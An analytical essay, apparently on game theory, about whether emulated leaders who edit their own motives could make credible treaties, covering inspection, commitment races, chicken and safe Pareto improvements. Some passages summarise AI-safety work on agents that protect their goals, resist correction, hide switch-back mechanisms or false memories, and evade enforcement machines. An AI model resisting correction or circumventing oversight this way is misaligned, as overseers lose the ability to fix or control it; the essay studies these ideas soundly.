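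Related methods allow two parties to compute a result from their secrets without revealing them to each other. A computer program could read from each leader's mind the worst deal that leader would accept, and report only the settlement halfway between the two limits. The leaders could not misstate their limits, as ordinary negotiators have reason to do, because the program would read them directly. But each side could work out the other's limit from the settlement. If A would accept no less than 0.3 and the program proposes 0.4, A can infer that B would let it have at most 0.5. The settlement would stand, but B would enter the next negotiation with its limit known.

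Reporting only whether some deal is possible reveals less. But if A can ask about one proposal after another, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to locate B's limit to within about a thousandth of the territory. The two sides would therefore have to restrict the number of questions as well as the answers.

Something similar has already worked without cryptography. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. According to Coe and Vaynman, the two sides later agreed on inspections at far fewer places. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 followed. Its negotiators accepted that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, because inspections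 only had to deter cheating.

### What if rivals can see a decision to arm?

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied wars that begin because one state is trying to arm. As Coe and Vaynman summarise the result, arming or a war to prevent it can happen only if the rival is uncertain whether the state has chosen to arm. If the rival could see that choice at once, it could threaten certain punishment, so the state would not arm and the rival would not need to attack. Coe and Vaynman add that uncertainty alone does not explain this, since the arming state could remove it by opening up. It keeps its secrets because its rival cannot promise not to exploit them.

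This matters for emulated leaders because detecting a past decision is easier than predicting a future one. To trust a promise, inspectors must learn how a leader will react to a temptation ten years away. To find a secret weapons programme, they may only need to learn whether the leader remembers ordering one. They could question many copies of the leader, or look for a reaction to details that only somebody who knew of the programme would recognise. The leader would not need to edit its motives.

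Inspection of this kind can also work with much less reliable detection, because the inspectors get more than one chance. Suppose keeping an arms deal is worth 4 more to the arming state than losing it, a successful programme is worth 6 more than being punished, and the programme itself costs almost nothing. Under Coe and Vaynman's condition, if the programme has a 10% chance of success each year, a 6% chance of detection each year is enough to deter it. If the chance of success is 30%, the chance of detection must be about 21%. Both figures are well below the 73% the rising state's promise required. But even a perfect reading of a leader's mind would miss a programme the leader never learned of, and it might miss one that engineers had deleted from the leader's memory.

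The result also does not cover every shift in power. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the uncertainty is about whether a state has chosen to arm, whereas Fearon's rising state may have a faster-growing economy. B can see that growth and still fear what A will do with it. A threat to punish arming does not help if A gains power without deciding to arm. For this kind of rise, A would still need to edit its leader's motives and prove that it had done so.

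### War before anyone can inspect a leader

Emulation could itself produce such a rise. Hanson estimates that an economy of emulated workers would double every few weeks, because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. If output doubled once a month, a country with a six-month lead would have grown 64-fold before its rivals started. Assadi considers a less extreme possibility, in which faster growth raises one country's share of world output from about 15% to perhaps 95%. He also allows that several countries might speed up almost together, which would leave the balance of power roughly unchanged.

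Suppose A is about to take the lead, and its chance of winning a war will rise from 0.3 to 0.95. Once strong, A can demand the whole territory, so B would get at most 1 by waiting, compared with 5 by attacking now. Even if A took no more than it could win by fighting, waiting would be worth only 3.25 to B. An edited leader whose aversion to breaking promises was above 7 could prevent this war by promising to take at most 0.3 of the territory, but A's leader is still a human whose mind nobody can edit or inspect.

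This problem is worse because power would probably shift before leaders could make credible promises about the shift. A government could copy a million workers years before its engineers learned to edit one motive and check the result. Scanning would probably destroy the brain, so a president would also have to die before anyone could inspect an emulation of their mind.

B might not attack. In this example, it gains by attacking only if war would do it less than 6 worth of damage, and a nuclear war would do far more damage than most territories are worth. But if B feared for its independence rather than for a territory, even a very destructive war could seem better than waiting.

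The two states could try to manage the transition with older methods. Assadi describes a proposal that countries signing an environmental treaty deposit money that they would lose by breaking it, and suggests that peace treaties could work the same way. In the example, A would have to deposit more than 7 with someone it could not overpower after its rise. The states could instead limit the number of emulations. The computing centres would probably be large and hot enough to find from outside, much as battleship yards could be found between the wars. It would be harder to determine what the centres were used for, because the same hardware could run accountants or weapons designers, just as the aircraft factories of the 1930s could build airliners or bombers. A limit on all emulation hardware would avoid that problem, but each state would have to give up much of the growth that made the technology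 attractive.

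## Would a bound leader bind the state?

A treaty is supposed to bind a country, but motive editing changes only one copy of its leader. Suppose A's leader has edited itself to take no more than 0.3 of the territory, and B's inspectors have correctly confirmed this. A's government could still restore a saved state from before the edit, or have its engineers reverse the edit. An unedited copy of the leader might command the army while the edited one attends summits. Or the leader's rivals at home could win power by pointing out that the country gives up six-tenths of the territory by keeping the promise.

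B can accept only a small risk of this kind. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that somebody without the aversion takes control of A. From then on A demands 0.9, which leaves B with a total of 1. If V is what peace is worth to B while the edited leader is in control, then

V = 0.7 + 0.9[(1 − h)V + h],

which gives V = (0.7 + 0.9h)/(0.1 + 0.9h). B gets 5 by attacking at once, so it keeps the peace only if h is below about 5.6%. At that rate the edited leader would last 18 years on average, whereas an American president can win only two terms of four years. If h is 10%, peace is worth 4.2 to B, and B does better to attack a leader whose sincerity it does not doubt.

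### Would the leader undo its own edit?

Once A is strong, an aide might offer to remove the aversion. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, the numerical scores they give to outcomes, from modification. An agent that wants something will usually get less of it if its future self wants something else. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that lets an arsonist change its goal to burning books. He allowed a few exceptions, including one he credited to Shulman, in which an agent deters attack by giving itself a desire to take revenge even to its own detriment and showing that desire to its opponent.

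The leader's edit is the same type of exception. By the leader's old values, the edit raises its payoff from 1 to 3. After the edit, the leader judges by its new values, which give it reason to keep the aversion because removing it would lead to a breach the leader wants to avoid.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an early proof that an agent of this kind will not choose to modify its utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the result depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it set its own score permanently to the maximum. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the goals it will have then, so it uses the bug because its future self will be perfectly satisfied. An "ignorant" agent doesn't foresee that the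 change will affect its behaviour, so it is indifferent and may make the change by accident. A "realistic" agent foresees the effects and judges them by its present goals, so it leaves those goals alone because changing them would make it win fewer games.

People sometimes behave in each of these ways. Somebody who drinks to quiet a guilty conscience acts like the hedonistic agent, and an emulation of that person might accept the aide's offer for the same reason. A leader might also agree to a treatment for insomnia without realising that it would weaken the aversion. Even a leader who foresees everything might accept, depending on what it dislikes. The table assumes an aversion worth 7.

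| What the edited leader dislikes | Keeping the promise | Breaking it | Accepting a reversal, after which A takes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling guilty | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Being the one who breaks the promise | 3 | 2 | 9 if it regards the reversed leader as somebody else, otherwise 2 |
| Anyone in A breaking the promise | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Only a leader with the broadest aversion reliably refuses. But that aversion also gives the leader a reason to cancel an election that an opponent of the treaty would win. Engineers would have to balance it with a strong respect for the constitution, and B would then have to worry about elections again. Everitt and colleagues note that realistic agents also resist correction. If the engineers made a mistake in the edit, the leader would try to stop them from fixing it.

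### Reversals the leader does not choose

These theorems cover only changes an agent makes to itself. Everitt and colleagues explicitly set aside the possibility that someone else reverses them, which is a serious gap for a leader running on hardware that other people maintain. An aide could restore a file from before the edit without the leader's consent or any understanding of how the edit works. The restored leader would not remember the promise and would gain 6 by ignoring it.

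The leader's earlier self might also have prepared the reversal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a fictional AI that wants only to make paperclips and gives itself humane goals so that people will trust it. Later it worries that its earlier self hid a mechanism to switch it back and planted false memories to keep it from suspecting this. It spends a lot of computing power searching for the mechanism, since the switch would be a disaster by its new goals. Other agents will have the same worry, which lowers the value of making the change. B therefore has to inspect every machine that can write to the leader's file, as well as the file itself.

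Miller and colleagues also point out that the ability to edit oneself weakens the incentive to keep a good reputation. A government that breaks a treaty may lose others' trust for years, but an agent that can edit itself could break one promise and then visibly make itself trustworthy for the next.

### Successors who never made the promise

States already have this problem with human leaders, whose successors often want different things. Wolford (2012), in *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining*, models a dispute in which a new leader can renegotiate whatever the old one agreed, and in which making concessions can cost a leader their office. An incumbent who fears losing office may demand more than the rival will give, which leads to war. If the likely successor is more willing to fight than the incumbent, the rival may make extra concessions to help the incumbent stay in power.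 If the successor is less willing to fight, the rival may attack to bring about the change of leader sooner.

An edited leader is less willing than its likely successors to fight for more land, so B may want to keep it in office. Suppose the risk of losing the leader is 10% a year when it takes 0.3, but would fall to 2% if B let it take 0.4, because the extra land would keep it popular. Peace would then be worth 5.2 to B, a little more than attacking.

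The outlook is worse if concessions cannot keep the leader in office. *Wars of Succession* (Wolford 2018) studies a case in which a decisive war can protect a settlement from later renegotiation. The foreign state attacks a leader it knows prefers peace, because it expects a more aggressive successor to undo any peaceful settlement. B is in this position when h is above 5.6%, and it attacks even though the edit and the inspection have both worked.

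The promise may shorten the leader's time in office because, in the example, a challenger who offers to repudiate it can promise voters a gain of 6. *A certain gamble* (2023) argues that a change in a leader's preferences may lead to conciliatory policies, but that only a change in a state's governing institutions can be expected to end a rivalry. If that is right, B should care more about how A chooses its leaders than about what its current leader wants.

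Foreign states can make domestic politics support a treaty by punishing the leader who breaks it instead of the country. Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith examine this in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, using a prisoner's dilemma in which each side sees the other's conduct imperfectly. Foreign states that catch a leader cheating refuse to cooperate until that leader leaves office. Citizens then have a reason to remove the leader, and will do so if removal is easy enough. A leader who expects this has a reason not to cheat.

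Such a punishment is hard to apply to somebody who exists as a file. A could let one instance break the treaty, then blame it, delete it, and restore a copy from before the breach. If B punishes only the instance that cheated, A loses almost nothing. B could refuse to deal with any copy of that person, which would be a serious loss for the leader, but A could still elect somebody else. The method also assumes that A still needs B's cooperation, so it suits a trade agreement better than a promise that A can break only after it has become strong enough to take what it wants.

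### A leader who never has to leave

An emulation does not age, so its country might keep it in power indefinitely. Assadi observes that values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and that leaders who did not age could avoid this. This would help B, since an edited leader who stayed in power for a century would bring the yearly risk well below 5.6%.

Long tenure may also reduce the risk of fighting by giving rivals time to learn about each other. In *The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007), only the new leader knows how willing they are to fight. *Same as the Old Boss* tested this idea on rival states from 1918 to 2007. Disputes became less likely to escalate the longer a leader had held office, but only if the leader was a democratic leader with no ties to the previous leader's coalition or an autocrat who had inherited that coalition. Amanda Licht, a co-author,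 told Binghamton University that escalation becomes less likely "because both sides know what the other is willing to do". Inspection might give B the same knowledge about a new leader without years of waiting.

However, the prospect of a new leader can also keep the peace. The World's *The leftovers* (2021) describes research by the political scientist Robert Schub, who observes that peace has costs, such as the cost of deterring a rival. A state may put up with these costs if the rival's next leader might be easier to live with. According to PoliSciData, Schub finds that states in a costly peace are more likely to attack when the rival's leader is unlikely to be replaced. An immortal leader who had made no edit would remove this reason to wait. Editing should reduce the danger that B attacks, because B does not have to arm so heavily against a leader who will not attack.

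A country could also avoid succession by filling every important post with copies of the edited leader. Shulman suggests that copies with the same stable values could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force. No general or minister would want to reverse the edit. *Changing horses in midstream*, a study of civil wars, gives this some indirect support. It finds that a change of government leader helps a peace process only if the successor is an insider, because an outsider brings too much uncertainty. A copy would be as much of an insider as anyone could be. But Shulman warns that the same method could maintain either a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian state. A's citizens would have to give up choosing their government to make one treaty reliable.

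### Keeping the old file out of use

A less drastic approach is for A to destroy every saved state from before the edit. Hanson's estimate of one archive copy every five minutes implies more than 100,000 a year. A could erase all the copies it admits to having while B's inspectors watched, but it could not prove that nobody had kept another. A copy might fit on a handful of hard drives, which are much easier to hide than a missile. A's promise would be more convincing if the leader had run only on jointly guarded hardware since the original scan, but B would have had to cooperate long before there was a treaty to protect. Even if A erased every copy, it could still edit the leader again or choose a new one.

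Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that an earlier saved state of a mind should observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. This would protect a leader from a botched edit. But the earlier copy still has the old motives, so once A is strong, the copy would gain 6 by vetoing the edit, even if the edit had gone well. A could let the copy decide only while A was still weak, when a veto would mean war and a payoff of 1 instead of 3. The two states might then encrypt the saved file so that neither could open it without the other's key, but this would work only if no unencrypted copy existed.

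Another possible safeguard is hardware that proves which file is running. Existing chips can do a version of this by calculating a short fingerprint of the software they have loaded and signing it with a built-in secret key. B could check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the file its inspectors examined. But a mind changes whenever it learns something, so the fingerprint would be out of date almost immediately. The chip would instead have to certify that the leader had started from the inspected file and that only the approved emulation program had altered it since. Ordinary experience might still weaken the aversion. Regular resets to the saved state would prevent that, but they would also erase the leader's memories of recent events, such as cabinet meetings.

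This safeguard works only if A cannot extract the key from a chip it possesses, even with the resources of a state, and the manufacturer works for neither side. It also shows only which leader is running, not whom the army obeys. A's forces would also have to accept only orders signed by the chip, and B would have to be able to check that they did.

### Joint teams and treaty machines

Shulman's joint monitoring teams, which contain copies from both sides, would look for violations directly. Every team member would see the same sensory feeds and have an independent way of alerting the outside world, so a faction could not easily suppress a report. Shulman imagines the teams observing and testing everyone who might break the treaty. The proposal depends on the program enclosing the teams resisting tampering, on A admitting them everywhere they need to go, and on B being able to do something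 useful with a warning. In the rising-state example, once A was strong, B would get only 1 whether it fought or gave in, so a report then would come too late. If A's power grew gradually, teams that noticed a restored file early could still give B time to act.

Assadi credits Bostrom and Shulman with the idea of treaty bots, machines that would enforce an agreement themselves. Bostrom and Shulman think that for many purposes such a machine would need at least human-level intelligence to judge whether conduct counts as a breach. If both sides built the machine together, the more skilled side could hide flaws in it like those in the Underhanded C Contest. If the less skilled side designed it instead and the more skilled side inspected it, the more skilled side could not hide anything in the design and could find whatever the other had hidden. But the less skilled side might be unable to build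 a good enough machine.

One clear advantage of a treaty machine over a scanned brain is that its builders can design it to be readable. To enforce A's promise, it would also need to control A's forces, or command other forces strong enough to impose a penalty of more than 6 on A for taking the extra land. If it could do that reliably, editing the leader would be unnecessary. An unedited leader, a human president or a hostile successor would keep the promise, because breaking it would leave A worse off.

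Editing is more useful when the machine is imperfect. Omohundro warned that an intelligent system treats any barrier between itself and its goals as a problem to solve. An unedited leader would look for a way around the machine every year. If failed attempts carried no penalty, the machine would have to stop more than 94% of them to keep the yearly risk below 5.6%. If the leader has made the edit, and there is a 10% chance each year that somebody else in A tries to get around the machine, it needs to stop only about 45% of attempts. A weaker machine might therefore be enough for an edited leader but not for an unedited one. This calculation also assumes that B has verified the edit, so the two states would have to at least partly solve both problems, verifying the edit and building the machine, instead of solving one completely.

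### Is it the same leader, and did it agree freely?

Parfit argued that what matters in survival is Relation R, his name for psychological connectedness and continuity, rather than strict identity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or acting on an earlier intention. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A leader who gains one aversion keeps nearly all of these links, so on Parfit's view it survives the edit about as well as a person survives a religious conversion, and probably better. Removing its ambition and patriotism would leave fewer links.

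The unedited file also has these links to the person who made it. If A restores that file, the restored leader continues the original as well as the edited one does, and Parfit's theory gives no reason to prefer the one that made the promise. In Parfit's best-known case about changing values, a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he makes the document revocable only with his wife's consent and has her promise never to give it, even if he later begs her to. A's leader could similarly give B a veto over any reversal, which is closer to what B needs.

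Whether the leader agreed freely depends on what would have happened if it had refused. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects defeated systems to accept changes that preserve some of their goals over complete destruction. Accepting would be rational but hardly a free choice. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties similarly voids a treaty that one state obtains by coercing the other's negotiator, or by threatening force in breach of the United Nations Charter. If A's leader proposes the edit because both sides gain from the deal, its consent looks much more like signing a contract, even though refusing would probably lead to war.

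Courts can cancel a treaty, but a leader who has made a self-protecting edit would resist having it reversed. The leader's later approval is also poor evidence of willing agreement, since the edit may have produced it. Bostrom and Shulman make this point about minds that others have designed to consent, and conclude that informed consent is not always enough to protect them. A copy from before the edit would be a better witness to whether the leader agreed under duress, but B has good reason to insist that A destroy it.

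## Could the same powers make war more likely?

An engineer who can give a leader an aversion to breaking its promises can also give it an aversion to backing down. In the rising-state example, any fixed share for A between 0.1 and 0.5 suits both states at least as well as war. A's leader could edit itself to fight if offered less than 0.49, and if B's leader saw the edit, it would do best to let A have that share. But B's leader could edit itself to fight if A asked for more than 0.11. If both leaders make these edits before inspecting each other, they go to war, even though neither is bluffing.

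### The game of chicken

Game theorists study such clashes with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. For two states, A and B, swerving means giving way in a dispute. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A stands firm** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does best to defect whatever the other does. In chicken, each side does best to stand firm if the other will yield, and to yield if the other will stand firm. So if A can commit to standing firm and show this to B before B decides, B yields, and A gets a payoff of 3 while B gets 1. The edit would have to give A's leader an aversion to yielding worth more than 11, the difference between the payoffs from yielding to a firm rival and from fighting it.

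Now suppose each side must decide whether to commit to standing firm without seeing the other's choice. Let q be the chance that B commits. A gets 3(1 − q) − 10q = 3 − 13q by standing firm and 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q by yielding. These are equal when q is 1/12, so in the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each commits one time in 12. One time in 144, both commit and disaster follows. Each side averages 1.92, slightly less than the 2 it would get if both always yielded.

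That risk depends on each side judging the other correctly. A state does best to commit if it thinks its rival has less than a 1 in 12 chance of committing. If both states think this and act on it, both commit and disaster is certain.

The risk also grows if the dispute stays open until somebody commits. Suppose both leaders decide simultaneously each week whether to make the edit, and face the same choice the next week if neither does. A leader who always waits will eventually face a committed rival and get 1. If the rival commits with probability q each week, committing is worth 3 − 13q. In equilibrium this must also equal 1, so each side commits with probability 2/13 each week. The chance that they eventually commit in the same week is then 1 in 12 instead of 1 in 144. Each side averages 1, the same as if it had given in at the start.

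### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls this kind of contest a commitment race. He considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether a rival bullied them into their current options. Such agents make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to any threat they believe. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does, even though both would gain from learning more first. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to do it.

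One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that people can't summon a lifelong commitment to revenge at will, whereas an artificial agent could alter its code. Motive editing would give an emulated politician something close to this ability. But a copied politician would also have human pride, which makes bullying less rewarding. If there is a chance z that B would rather crash than give in to a bully, A gets 3 − 13z on average by committing first. If z is above 1/13, or about 8%, A would do better to accept an outcome that gives each of them 2. Kokotajlo described his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and he gives no model or data. The argument is most convincing for leaders who have edited out their pride, or whose rivals think they have.

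The outcome of a commitment race depends on what each side has learned when it commits, not on which side acts first in time. Suppose that B's leader has committed to standing firm. If A reads B's mind, A finds the commitment and yields. B can foresee this, and so has a reason to commit. If A is known never to look, B gains nothing by committing, because A will act the same way whatever B's mind contains. A may therefore prefer not to look, just as the player who could simulate an opponent for free sometimes ended up with the smaller share. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, made a similar point in *On Escalation* (1965). He imagined a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, which wins the game if the other driver is watching but leaves the first driver in trouble if not.

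A human president can't forget an intelligence briefing, but A could restore its emulated leader to a state saved before it read B's file. A could even let B verify that the restored leader doesn't know what the file contained. However, a leader who refuses to read the file can't verify B's promises either, so A would avoid B's threats and also lose the inspections that make treaties possible. A might try to have its inspectors report only on B's promises. B could defeat this by making its promise and its threat parts of a single edit.

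*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that advanced AI systems avoid commitment races by not simulating each other until they have committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and then defended only a narrower claim, that the method could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating to disaster.

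### Leaving something to chance

Threatening certain war is a crude way to win a game of chicken. Schelling noticed that a state can instead threaten a risk of war that it doesn't fully control, for example by sending ships into a crowded strait where a nervous captain might fire. He called this brinkmanship, and compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper and more slippery further down. Two climbers roped together on the slope can frighten each other by moving down it.

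The payoffs above show how much risk of war is enough to make B yield. Suppose that A binds itself to run a risk r of war if B stands firm, and to yield if war doesn't break out. B then gets 3 − 13r on average by standing firm and 1 by yielding, so it yields if r is above 2/13, or about 15%. If A has misjudged B, and B stands firm anyway, a threat of about this size leads to war about one time in six, while a threat of certain war would lead to war every time.

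At the other extreme is the doomsday machine in Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), a computer that would monitor the enemy and destroy all human life if the enemy committed any act on a published list. Kahn thought it would deter very well, since nobody could doubt the threat. He still rejected it, because a single failure would kill everyone and no government could control it once it had started. An aversion to yielding worth more than 11 is a smaller version of this machine, because the leader will fight a war that leaves its country 11 worse off than yielding would, even if the challenge was a mistake.

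Precise editing would let a leader make the milder threat instead. A could bind its leader to draw a random number in public and fight only if the number falls in the lowest 16%. Human leaders find this hard because a rival will suspect them of ignoring a result they don't like. But if B survives one draw and still doesn't yield, A will be tempted to draw again, and four draws would bring the total chance of war to 50%. B's leader could also edit itself to fear war less, and A would then need to threaten a larger risk to make it yield.

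### A power that can lose nine-tenths of its people

Copying could reduce the fear of war without any editing. Shulman imagines two powers, one populated by superorganisms and the other by individuals who each care about their own survival. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. The individuals would see a 90% chance of death as a terrible evil. The superorganisms could use the spoils of war to build hardware and restore their numbers, so they would regard the loss as no worse than the everyday deletion and replacement of copies.

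Suppose whoever strikes first is certain to win the whole territory. Under Fearon's condition for a first strike, each side will then be deterred only if its peaceful share is at least 1 minus its losses from the war, measured as a fraction of the territory's value.

| | War costs A | War costs B | Smallest share A will accept | Smallest share B will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary states | More than 1 | More than 1 | 0 | 0 |
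| A is made of copies | 0.1 | More than 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both are made of copies | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Two ordinary states can keep the peace under any division of the territory, because neither would choose to suffer the other's retaliation. If only A is made of copies, peace is still possible, but B has to give up at least nine-tenths of the territory. If both are made of copies, no division satisfies both, and each has to expect the other to attack.

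Shulman's example depends on the survivors being able to rebuild quickly. Retaliation against chip factories and power stations would hurt superorganisms much more than the loss of copies, and a rival could also threaten the shared aim the copies are willing to die for. In a state with one emulated leader and millions of human citizens, the leader could survive a war as a file in a bunker, but it would still fear war if it cared about its citizens. B's inspectors would therefore want to check that A hadn't edited out this concern.

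### Commitments that depend on the other side's

Conditional commitments might prevent some of these disasters. Each leader could commit to yield if the other has made the same commitment and to stand firm otherwise. If both do this, both yield and get 2 each. A leader who commits to anything else faces a firm rival and gets at most 1. But a leader bound in this way must also fight a rival that has already committed to standing firm, and both get −10. A leader who makes an exception for such rivals avoids the war, but then any rival can get 3 by being first to commit to standing firm.

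Conditions are also useless if neither side can read the other in time. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, DiGiovanni (2026) describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demanding 60% of some resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before finding out that the two are incompatible. Two governments could agree that no edit becomes binding for a month, so that inspectors have time to report. This would prevent accidental clashes, but a government that wanted to commit first would make its edit in secret.

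Programs can clash even when they read each other perfectly. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. Each person prefers a different slot, and they get nothing if the assistants choose different ones. Each expects the other to submit a program that demands its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that never does. So each submits a program that never gives way, and they never meet. Each person wrongly predicted what the other would submit, and by the time the programs read each other it was too late to correct the mistake.

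### Surrogate goals

Another approach accepts that some threats will fail and tries to limit the harm when they do. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed one version in unpublished work in 2016, and a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann named it. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines that Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice changes her own desires so that she also strongly wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, nobody dies.

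An emulated leader might similarly come to dread the destruction of an empty replica of its capital as much as the destruction of the capital itself. Humans can hardly do this on purpose, although Baumann tentatively suggests that anger at flag-burning may work in a similar way. Emulation would also help convince the rival that the new goal is real, which is the main requirement. Baumann thinks a threatener might verify the goal by running a faithful simulation of its target.

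It is hard to make threats against the replica exactly as attractive as threats against the city. If the replica is too expensive or difficult to destroy, B will go on threatening the city, and if it is too easy to destroy, B will make more threats than before. Much of what stops B from threatening a real city is that a nuclear attack on it would probably bring retaliation, but blowing up an empty replica might cost B only the price of a missile. B would therefore need a surrogate for its own losses too. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the new goal is hard to calibrate because the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

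The goal also has to last. Once the leader dreads losing the replica, it has a reason to hide the dread from rivals, remove it, or replace it with a dread of something else. Baumann recommends announcing the change before making it, and suggests that the agent could also care about keeping its new values. For a leader, that would be another self-protecting edit, and A's government could undo it by restoring a copy saved before the edit.

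### Making every outcome better

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if that holds no matter how the players would otherwise have played, so they don't need to agree on who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, give an example in which melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each country can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement. A country that claims the whole seaway while its rival claims only the disputed part suffers from international outrage, so by default both claim only the disputed part. This leaves a game of chicken over whether to send their navies. If both make announcements,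 each gets a payoff of 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10.

The two countries could do better if one controlled the whole seaway, which would be worth 8 to that country and −1 to the other. They can't agree on which one it should be, since each may expect to win the game of chicken and get 5. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that each country instead write "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper. They turn the papers over at the same time, then carry out the lottery they agreed on in advance for that combination.

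| What the papers show | Payoffs without the papers | Payoffs with the papers | What the countries do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20%: both announce; 40% each: one country gets the whole seaway |
| One "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Two-thirds: the "navy" country gets the whole seaway; one-third: the other does |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 50%: both announce; 50%: both send their navies |

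Every payoff v has become 0.6v + 2. (The paper lists −5.5 in the last case, but its formula gives −4.) Multiplying payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which gamble a player prefers. In both versions, a country chooses the navy if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is below 3/13. So each country should write on its paper what it would have done in reality. Whatever that is, neither country is worse off and at least one is better off. If they would have gone to war, they now do so only half the time.

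This assumes that leaders take the pieces of paper as seriously as warships and honour the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that courts or concern for reputation could enforce it, but no court can force a powerful state to give up a seaway. Editing leaders to be averse to breaking the agreement would help. Emulation might also revive the original 2022 scheme, in which players send representatives with altered goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think that this requires more transparency than anyone can expect when the people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their own heads. An emulated leader whom inspectors could read might be an exception.

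In the seaway dispute, unlike many others, a joint agreement can create extra value for the countries to share. In this section's first game of chicken, the payoff pairs of 3 and 1, 2 and 2, and 1 and 3 each add up to the maximum of 4, so improving any of them for one side would hurt the other. A safe improvement therefore has to leave 1, 2 and 3 unchanged, and the only formula of the form mv + b that does this also leaves −10 unchanged.

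Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, offer a way around this if the players can contract with an outsider, such as a neutral bank. In the chicken example, the two states could agree that if their papers show that both would stand firm, both will actually yield and pay the bank 12 each. Each then ends up with 2 − 12 = −10, as if they had fought. The bank expects to collect 24 one time in 144, an average of 1/6, so it could pay each state up to 1/12 in advance. Each state is then better off by its advance payment whatever happens, and there is no war. But the states would have to pay a sum as painful as a war, and the bank would profit from provoking a standoff.

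### When a softer landing invites more risk

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study programs that renegotiate. Each program first determines what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they carry out their original plans. Two states about to fight might instead hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, like the one in Powell's argument about indivisible prizes.

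DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, each player would want to use such a program, and neither would end up with less than the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the chicken game that payoff is 1, so a standoff would leave each side no worse off than yielding does. The players have to be certain that their rivals won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. They also have to read each other's programs exactly and choose their own independently, which rules out one side moving first.

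Making a standoff safer can make standing firm more attractive. If everybody knows that a standoff will give each side 1 instead of −10, standing firm gives 3 if the rival yields and 1 if it doesn't, while yielding gives 2 and 1 in the same cases. Standing firm is never worse, so both sides do it and get 1 each, less than the 1.92 they averaged when a standoff gave −10. Making standoffs less harmful is a safe improvement only if both sides make the same demands as they would have made without the change.

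DiGiovanni discusses two ways to define this condition. Under the first, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its rival accepts the safer arrangement. Under the second, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the rival would refuse. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the rival would refuse, meets the first condition but not the second. Which condition rivals should insist on is still an open question. An emulation might offer unusually good evidence on the second, because inspectors could run a copy of the leader that believes the rival has refused and see what it demands.

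### Which deal is fair?

Even two leaders who can read each other completely may not agree on how to share what they save by avoiding war. By the folk theorem, a suitable pair of programs can make almost any division stable, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one division over another. By inspecting B, A can learn which deal B will insist on, but not whether to accept it. In the chicken game, the two sides could toss a coin to decide who yields, which is worth 2 to each. A state that expects to win the standoff and get 3 would refuse the toss, and if both states expect to win, both refuse.

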